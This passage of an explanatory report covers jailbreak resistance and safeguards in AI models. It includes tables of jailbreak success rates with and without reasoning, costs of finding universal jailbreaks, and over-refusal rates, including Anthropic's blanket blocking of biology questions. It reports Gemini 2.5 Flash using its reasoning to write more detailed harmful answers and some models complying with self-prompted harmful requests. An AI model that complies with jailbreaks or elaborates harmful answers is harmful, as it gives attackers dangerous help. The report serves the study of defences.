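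One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Another may be that Moonshot made the cuts late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking could have carried over. Removing the material from the start might work better, though it would be far more expensive to test.

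The method should work better for subjects that depend on rare, specialised facts than for hacking. It is poorly suited to much of what models wrote in the self-prompting study. Describing a scam, for example, mostly requires knowledge of persuasion, banking and email, and removing those subjects would make a model unfit for ordinary use.

Guo and colleagues mention a related option, machine unlearning, which is meant to remove unsafe concepts from a trained model. They expect unlearning to make models less capable in other ways, which could discourage companies from adopting it.

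### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to notice that a prompt is an attack. Whether it then refuses depends on the model. An independent researcher tested 23 models with a reusable jailbreak and has not published the prompt. The test used 179 requests about weapons and hacking, and counted only answers with the highest possible StrongREJECT score. Where possible, each model ran with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and with reasoning set to high:

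| Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning protected the Kimi models well. K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86 per cent of its reasoning texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning, apparently because it used the extra steps to work out a more detailed harmful answer. Google's later models improved with reasoning but remained vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests without reasoning and 19 with it.

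These attacks had specific harmful goals, but reasoning models were similarly split in the self-prompting study, where o1 and o3 resisted while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

Reasoning also gives a separate monitor more text to check. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 64 per cent of the jailbreak requests returned no text when reasoning was off, and 100 per cent returned none when it was on. This suggests that Meta checks the reasoning as well as the answer. Checking the reasoning could help against self-prompting if a model plans its forbidden questions before writing them, because the subjects would appear in the reasoning before the model wrote any answer.

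### What it costs to break current systems

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares complete systems by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combined known attack methods and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models.

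| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for the weakest domain, $58 for every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

The prices assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit with little effort or skill. On some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a model that passed is not necessarily secure. The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar figures because all four faced the same attacks.

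Attacking Grok 4.5 costs less when the attacker has no fixed subject. Someone who needs a technique for every domain pays $58, while someone who would accept any domain pays $24. An untargeted attacker needs only one prohibited answer, on any subject, so both figures overstate the cost of an untargeted success. FAR.AI tested only weapons, explosives and hacking, so the estimate of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 doesn't apply to getting it to write about fraud or election lies.

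GPT-5.6 Sol's result is probably due largely to the safeguards around the model, because the model alone refused only 59 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own cyberattack tests. The two tests used different attacks, so this evidence is only suggestive. The newer GPT-6 Astra refuses far more often, which should make the system less dependent on its classifiers.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) acknowledges that outside testers have still found universal jailbreaks in well-defended systems, including early versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

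### The price in harmless requests

The main drawback of stronger safeguards for users is over-refusal. The measured rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester counts. Anthropic's 0.05 per cent is a share of ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to any forbidden subject. The 5.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 without TERM comes from requests that testers chose because they look dangerous, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's system is a hundred times more precise.

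A low average refusal rate can also hide a serious problem for a few people. If one request in 2,000 came from a virologist, and a classifier wrongly blocked all of those requests and no others, its refusal rate would be only 0.05 per cent, but the system would be useless to virologists.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and its system passed them to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it expected many false alarms but judged the possible misuse too dangerous. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

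In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the other model, Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85 per cent. People could ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

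Blocking a whole subject until classifiers improve would be much harder to accept for the subjects that dominate self-prompting. Most people can do without a chatbot's help in virology, but a chatbot that refused every question about money, crime or medicine would lose much of its everyday use. A broad filter for untargeted attacks therefore has to be precise from the start.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed some model launches rather than impose a broad block, because it had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.
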